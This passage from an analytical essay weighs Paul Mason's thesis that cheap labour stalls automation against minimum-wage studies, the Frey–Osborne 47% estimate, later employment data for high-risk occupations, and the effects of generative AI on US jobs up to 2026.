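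The three terms measure how much of each kind of task an occupation involves. Routine tasks are again those that follow rules. Manual tasks here are physical actions in no predictable order, such as driving a taxi, and abstract tasks require high-level thinking. Lordan and Neumark counted the top third of occupations as automatable. They then estimated how the automatable share of low-skilled employment changed when a state's minimum wage rose, allowing for lasting differences between areas and for nationwide changes in a given year.

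On average, 30% of low-skilled employment was automatable by their measure. The elasticity was −0.10, so a 10% rise in the minimum wage would lower that share by about 1% of its value, to about 29.7%. In manufacturing the elasticity was −0.18, so the same rise would lower the share from 41% to a little over 40%. Lordan (2019), in *People versus machines in the UK*, repeated the test for Britain and also found a modest overall effect, though a larger one in more recent years.

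Mason is right about the direction of the effect, but it is small. Ordinary increases in the minimum wage affect few jobs, so it is hard to believe that low pay alone was holding back an industrial revolution. A much larger increase might do more, but we can't tell from these data.

The two studies also count jobs rather than machines. A factory that closes or moves production abroad loses routine jobs without installing any robots. Lordan and Neumark cite a study by Aaronson and Phelan that found minimum-wage rises reduced employment in routine cognitive jobs but not in routine manual ones. Car washing is manual work, so the evidence is weakest for the sort of job Mason chose as his example.

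### Bank clerks, warehouses and craft cheese

Automation has stalled only where a machine could already do the work. This is true of the car wash, where machines did the job before men replaced them. Mason's other favourite case, the warehouse, is less clear. He told Pawłowski about a woman on the minimum wage and a zero-hours contract whose employer wanted to direct her movements through a camera and a GPS unit that she would wear. Mason thought it obvious that the whole warehouse could be automated, and that the company used people because they were cheaper.

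Pawłowski answered with an example from the economics writer Tim Harford. In Harford's warehouse, a computer system called Jennifer plans each worker's route and tells them what to pick up, but the company still needs people to recognise objects and know how to handle them. Mason thinks a similar warehouse employs people because their wages are low, whereas Harford's explanation is what Frey and Osborne call the bottleneck of perception and manipulation. If Harford is right, paying the workers more would not have produced a robot to replace them in 2017.

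Mason called this way of thinking "anthropomorphic". He said people should ask what would make a job unnecessary, rather than how a machine could do it. A team paints the Forth Bridge in Scotland, for example, but engineers can build the next bridge from a material that needs no paint instead of inventing a robot painter. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a task is safe from automation because it is fiddly. But the change has to wait until the bridge is replaced, and Mason offered no equivalent for the warehouse.

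Harford's other example was bank clerks. After cash machines arrived, banks employed more people, who sold loans and other products instead of handing out money. Mason replied, "That's not a proof". He thought it showed only that companies would hold on to labour "instead of doing real automation".

That reply does not fit his own theory. The banks bought the machines instead of relying on cheap labour, the machines took over the task, and employment still grew. If Mason can count this as stalled automation too, then both job losses and job gains confirm his thesis. This case counts against him, although one occupation can't show what will happen to the rest.

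Newman objects in Left Futures that the amount of work a society needs is not fixed, because people's rising expectations create new demand. He points to the growing market for tattooists, bakers and brewers, and to dairy farms that responded to collapsing milk prices by making craft cheese. He also thinks Mason mistakes the cost of one more copy for the cost of a product. A company spends heavily on developing something new and recovers the money while it can still charge a premium, so cheap copying need not end innovation or the skilled jobs it supports.

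Mason conceded part of this to Pawłowski, saying that technology "can and it will" create new jobs, above all in green technology and in automation itself. He replied that development costs are falling too, since a film composer can now use electronic instruments instead of an orchestra. When businessmen told him that capitalism had always come up with higher-value goods, he answered, "It always has but there's no guarantee it will."

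That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Mason made in Barcelona, where he said that automation was already destroying high-value jobs faster than it created them. Newman's argument has a difficulty too, because craft cheese needs customers with money to spare, and he expects high-wage industries to provide them. An economy of car washers and sandwich makers would have fewer such customers, so his answer depends on governments and companies investing enough to keep well-paid work going.

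### A basic income to pay for automation

Mason wanted higher wages, shorter hours and a basic income, and he wanted governments to set an example by automating their own services. Higher wages would make machines worth buying. The basic income would let people accept the machines, because losing a job would no longer mean losing all their income. Lordan and Neumark found that low-skilled workers in automatable jobs were more likely to end up without work or in a worse job after a minimum-wage rise, which shows why people would need the basic income.

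In Barcelona he described the basic income as "a one-off subsidy for automation". He meant a temporary scheme rather than a single payment. The state would fund it by taxing the market sector, and that revenue would run out as people moved more of their activity out of the market.

Such a payment might not make labour more expensive. If it lets a car washer turn down £5 an hour, the owner has to offer more and may switch to a machine. But if it lets the worker get by on £5 an hour, the state is subsidising hand washing. The result depends on whether people can live on the payment alone, and Mason named no amount in Barcelona. He also proposed there that basic services such as housing and transport be made much cheaper, so that people could "survive on less wages", but this could make it easier for employers to keep wages low.

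Mason was not consistent about who should receive a basic income. In *PostCapitalism* he wanted to pay people "just to exist". In Barcelona he said he never used the words "unconditional" or "universal", and proposed making the payment depend on taking part in the life of the city, for example in groups that help people manage mental illness or obesity. A year later, when talking to Pawłowski, he again spoke of a "universal basic income".

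The sociologists Pitts and Dinerstein (2017), in *Postcapitalism, Basic Income and the End of Work*, doubt that any version of basic income would lead out of capitalism. In their view, capitalism is defined less by work than by people having to get money and buy what they need to live. A basic income changes who pays them, but they still need money to live. Workers can fight an employer over wages, but a payment from the state makes them dependent on whoever governs.

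Pitts and Dinerstein's main example is India, where Narendra Modi's government was considering a basic income in 2017. The plan was affordable only if a quarter of the population received nothing, and paying people through compulsory biometric identity cards would have given the government more power to decide who got the money. Pitts and Dinerstein admit that the Indian plan differed in scope from proposals in Britain or France. State pensions also create a similar dependence, and few people regard them as a step towards tyranny. But the objection is stronger against the scheme Mason outlined in Barcelona than against the one in his book, because the Barcelona scheme would require an official to judge whether each person had taken part enough. Pitts and Dinerstein describe a plan by Italy's Five Star Movement that required recipients to be available for work and to do something useful for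 their municipality.

They also argue that automating a whole economy would itself take class struggle, which they think Mason and similar writers leave out. Mason's own account of why automation stalls supports this. If firms prefer men with rags to machines because unions are weak, stronger unions would raise wages and push firms towards machines, even if the state had not introduced a basic income.

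## What happened to jobs after 2013

Both Mason, who thought automation had stalled, and someone who thinks Frey and Osborne were simply wrong could feel vindicated by a country with plenty of jobs in 2026. Assessing their views requires separating three claims that people who quote the 47% tend to treat as one. Frey and Osborne claimed that machines could do the work of certain occupations. Many readers took this to mean that those occupations would shrink. Mason claimed that work as a whole would shrink, because information technology removes jobs "faster than new work can be invented".

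These claims need different evidence, since telemarketing, for example, can collapse while hospitals hire. Timing also matters, because Frey and Osborne wrote of a "decade or two", and the second decade doesn't end for about seven years.

### Did the riskier occupations shrink?

High-risk jobs mostly grew in number, but more slowly than low-risk ones. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, compared occupations in 21 countries and found that employment rose by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones between 2012 and 2019. According to a later OECD summary, the study counted the riskier half of occupations as "high risk", a much looser standard than Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7.

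If the two halves start with 50 jobs each, the riskier half ends with 53 and the other with 59. The riskier half's share of employment falls from 50% to 47.3%, even though it has gained jobs. According to the OECD's policy brief on the study, countries with more automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if exposure to automation reduced total employment.

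Georgieff and Milanez also found that workers with little education, who were already concentrated in the occupations at high risk of automation, became more so, yet their employment rate did not fall behind that of other groups. They explain this largely by the falling number of such workers. Slow job growth in these occupations did little harm because fewer people needed the jobs, but a country can't count on such a decline every decade.

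Handel (2022), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, examined 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Their employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. It rose by 13.9% in occupations that earlier computers had hardly changed, such as cleaning, truck driving and fast food, but by only 2.7% in those that older software and the internet had already changed, such as telemarketing and programming. This does not fit the expectation that new machines would affect jobs more than old ones. But the list is a poor test of Frey and Osborne's scores, since it includes surgeons, whom they had labelled as safe, and the period begins five years before their paper.

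Handel reads the 47% as a forecast that jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years. He points out that this implies a fall of roughly 25% per decade, because 0.75 × 0.75 is 0.56. From 1999 to 2018, only 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast. The comparison is unfair to Frey and Osborne, who never predicted such a fall, but it is a fairer test of the unqualified prediction in Mason's 2014 lecture.

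*Oops* (2022), by the US technology think tank ITIF, also treats the estimate as a prediction of lost jobs, but it checks each occupation's risk score against job growth. Up to the end of 2021, occupations with higher scores tended to do worse. The correlation was 0.26 in magnitude, so the scores account for only about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in job growth. The number of insurance underwriters, near the top of the risk list, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, at the very bottom, fell by 8.9%.

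The most recent check covers 2019 to 2024. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) matched 70 occupations to Frey and Osborne's scores. On average, employment fell by 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the medium-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones.

The medium group did worst, but the averages count a tiny occupation as much as a huge one. One of the high-risk occupations is modelling, where employment rose by 131%. Without modelling, the high-risk average is also about −6%. The 70 occupations are not a representative sample, because they come from a list of the jobs where an AI assistant was most and least useful, and the pandemic hit some of them much harder than others. Still, three checks with different data gave similar results. The scores help a little in predicting which occupations will do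 badly, and the high-risk group as a whole came nowhere near disappearing.

### Telemarketers, forklift drivers and interpreters

Individual occupations show why the link is so weak. The table takes its 2008–18 changes from Handel and its scores and later changes from Broady and colleagues.

| Occupation | Frey–Osborne score | Jobs, 2008–18 | Jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% | −51% |
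| Forklift and similar drivers | 0.93 | +1% | +28% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +32% | −7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +49% | −9% |
| Journalists | 0.07 | −28% | −6% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | no figure | +4% |

Telemarketers had the highest score in the forecast, and their numbers halved twice. But Handel reports that the Bureau's researchers attributed the earlier fall mostly to caller ID and "do not call" registries, which let people avoid sales calls. So although the forecast correctly identified a shrinking occupation, it was probably wrong about why telemarketing jobs declined in that decade.

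The Bureau had expected telemarketing to shrink by only 11% between 2008 and 2018. This miss supports Frey and Osborne's complaint that official projections lag behind technology. But the Bureau also erred in the other direction. It expected a slight fall in the number of labourers who move freight and stock, and their number rose by 27.5%.

The growth of online shopping probably explains much of that rise, and perhaps the rise in forklift driving too. Suppose a warehouse needs ten workers to ship 100 orders, and new equipment cuts that to seven. If orders double, the warehouse needs 14. Employment rises even though the machines have reduced the labour needed for each order. It will fall only when orders grow more slowly than output per worker.

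Among the occupations Frey and Osborne thought safe, writing is the one whose technology generative AI has changed most. Payroll jobs for writers and authors nevertheless grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024, and their pay rose by 16% before inflation. These figures leave out the self-employed, so if a magazine keeps its staff writer but stops commissioning freelancers, the loss doesn't appear in the table.

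Interpreters may be the better warning, because their case shows that an occupation can grow during the early years of a technology and shrink later. Their numbers grew by half while machine translation was improving quickly, and the Bureau projected another 20% rise by 2029, but the occupation began to shrink instead. Five years that include a pandemic can't establish the cause of the decline.

Frey and Osborne gave fashion models an automation score of 0.98. ITIF cited this as absurd, since models have "little chance of automation". A year later Frey and Osborne could point to companies generating digital models in large numbers, so they had the stronger argument about the technology. But the number of human models had more than doubled by 2024.

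### Creative and social work after ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne returned to their three bottlenecks and asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do. They largely conceded that they had underestimated machines' social intelligence, since chatbots could now persuade, negotiate and joke. Their new rule was that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". They expected work to remain human where people meet in person and build trust over years, as doctors do with patients.

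Frey and Osborne conceded less about creativity. They thought generative AI could recombine existing styles but could not make a conceptual leap, and gave Marcel Duchamp's urinal as an example of an artwork no prompt would have produced. Their view of physical work hardly changed. They still expected robots to do best in places that engineers had simplified for them, such as warehouses, because elsewhere a mistake can kill someone, as with a driverless car.

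Parts of this reappraisal became outdated faster than the original paper did. In 2023, Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already close to their limit, because developers were running out of text and could not keep spending so much on computing power. Models have improved enormously since then, including at work that requires original ideas. Broady and colleagues describe robots that recover from dropping an object, language models that scored 82% on tests of emotional intelligence where people scored 56%, and an announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now review code instead of writing it. All three bottlenecks limit automation less than they did in 2013. The 47% is therefore out of date as a measure of what machines can do, and the occupations it most obviously omits are in offices and studios.

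Broady and colleagues compared employment across occupations using scores that Tomlinson and other researchers had built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The scores measure how much of an occupation's work people successfully used Copilot for. Between 2019 and 2024, employment in 38 occupations with the highest scores rose by 4%, from just under 8.3 million to 8.62 million, while employment in 35 with the lowest scores fell by about 1%.

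This comparison reflects the pandemic more than AI, because many of the low-scoring jobs involve physical work that stopped in 2020. ChatGPT also came out only in November 2022, and a tenth of the world's population had adopted it by July 2025, so most of its spread falls in the last part of the period or after it. Employment in the high-scoring group peaked in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024, but the change is too small to tell us much. The totals also don't separate workers by age, and if employers keep their experienced staff but stop hiring graduates, the size of an occupation will barely change for several years.

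More recent signs come from company announcements. Broady and colleagues cite plans by Meta to cut a tenth of its staff in May 2026 while reorganising around AI, and layoffs at Oracle that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees as it builds data centres. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted about 300,000 announced job cuts in the US in the first four months of 2026, half as many as in the same months of 2025. The firm suggested that even where AI was not replacing technology workers, employers were shifting money from their wages to AI.

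Frey and Osborne expected pay to fall before employment did. They drew a comparison with Uber. Satellite navigation let anyone find an address, so more people could drive for a living, and drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10% when Uber entered a city. Generative AI might similarly lower pay in writing or design by making beginners nearly as good as experienced workers. In one study they cite, customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and novices gained most. This is close to the version of Mason's argument that survived Thompson's criticism, in which people keep working but have less to spend.

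### Is there less work?

Mason's claim that information technology destroys work faster than the economy can create it has so far not held true in the United States. ITIF counted 16 million more jobs in 2022 than in 2013, with unemployment at 3.7%. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), a report on the official figures. If the claim had been true since Mason first made it, unemployment should be much higher after twelve years.

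The job market was weaker in November than the unemployment rate suggests. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which compiles the official data, puts 61.8% of adults in the labour force and 59.3% in work. So about 2.5 of every 100 adults are looking for a job, and the unemployment rate is 2.5 divided by 61.8, or 4.0%. If a fifth of those job-seekers gave up, the rate would drop to 3.3% without anyone being hired.

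The American labour force shrank by a million in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thinks employers are running out of people to hire, which would be the opposite of what Mason predicted. But hourly pay rose by only 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers desperate for staff would probably offer more. Retirement, lower immigration and people giving up looking for work could each shrink a labour force, but only the last would support Mason's case.

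### A wrong forecast or stalled automation?

High employment doesn't settle the argument about automation, because it has at least three possible explanations. Machines may have been unable to do the work. They may have been able to do it but cost more than cheap labour, as Mason believes. Or they may have taken over much of the work while people moved into other jobs, as farm labourers did in the twentieth century. Other figures should differ depending on which explanation is right.

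| If this is what happened | Productivity | Investment in labour-saving machines | When wages rise | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could not do the work | Slow growth | Low | Firms have nothing to install | Of any kind |
| Machines could, but people were cheaper | Slow growth | Low | Firms install machines | Mostly low-paid |
| Machines took over and new work appeared | Fast growth | High | Firms install more machines | Different from the old ones |

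ITIF called growth in productivity, or output per hour of work, "anemic at best" between 2013 and 2022, which counts against the idea that machines had replaced a great deal of labour in those years. ITIF concluded that Frey and Osborne had believed the hype about new technology. Mason could use the same slow growth to argue that firms were refusing to automate. As the table shows, both accounts predict slow growth, so it can't settle which is right.

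The mix of new jobs fits Mason's argument better. In Handel's figures, the American economy gained 10 million jobs between 2008 and 2018. Fast food and counter work added 957,000, customer service 720,000, and moving freight and stock 637,000. Those three occupations, none of them well paid, gained 2.3 million jobs, equal to 23% of the net increase. All three had appeared in the automation literature as jobs that machines would soon take. Mason said this would happen when labour is cheap, but it would also happen if robots still couldn't do tasks such as packing a bag or dealing with an angry customer.

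Wages offer a better test, because a rise in pay should bring in machines only where suitable machines exist. Studies of minimum wages found a small effect in the direction Mason's argument needs. Broady and colleagues' figures for 2019 to 2024 are mixed. Dishwashers' pay rose by 36% and their numbers fell by 8%, which would fit restaurants buying better machines or closing during the pandemic. Forklift drivers' pay rose by 26% and employers hired 28% more of them. Growing demand may have pushed up both their pay and their jobs, so the test needs a case where something other than demand changed the wage.

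The car wash, where five men with rags replaced a machine, remains Mason's clearest case. Frey and Osborne list car washers, alongside lamplighters and lift operators, among the occupations that history has shown machines can replace. Both can be right, because owners may choose to hire people for work that machines can do. But we can't infer from one trade that went back to hand labour how many others would automate if labour cost more.

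Investment has changed most since Mason wrote. Rainey attributes part of November's growth in manufacturing jobs to "massive investment in artificial intelligence", and construction was hiring too. Companies are now spending heavily on machines, so it is hard to maintain Mason's conclusion that automation as a whole has stalled. His reasoning about costs holds up better. If employers automate where labour is expensive, they should start with programmers rather than car washers, and the cuts at Meta and Oracle are at least consistent with that.

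Generative AI also weakens the argument that office jobs survive because labour is cheap. An AI assistant usually costs far less than an employee, and by Mason's theory of information goods it should become even cheaper. If translators, clerks and writers still keep their jobs, low wages can't be the main reason. The software may be unable to do the whole job, firms may be slow to reorganise around it, or customers may want more of the work once it gets cheaper.
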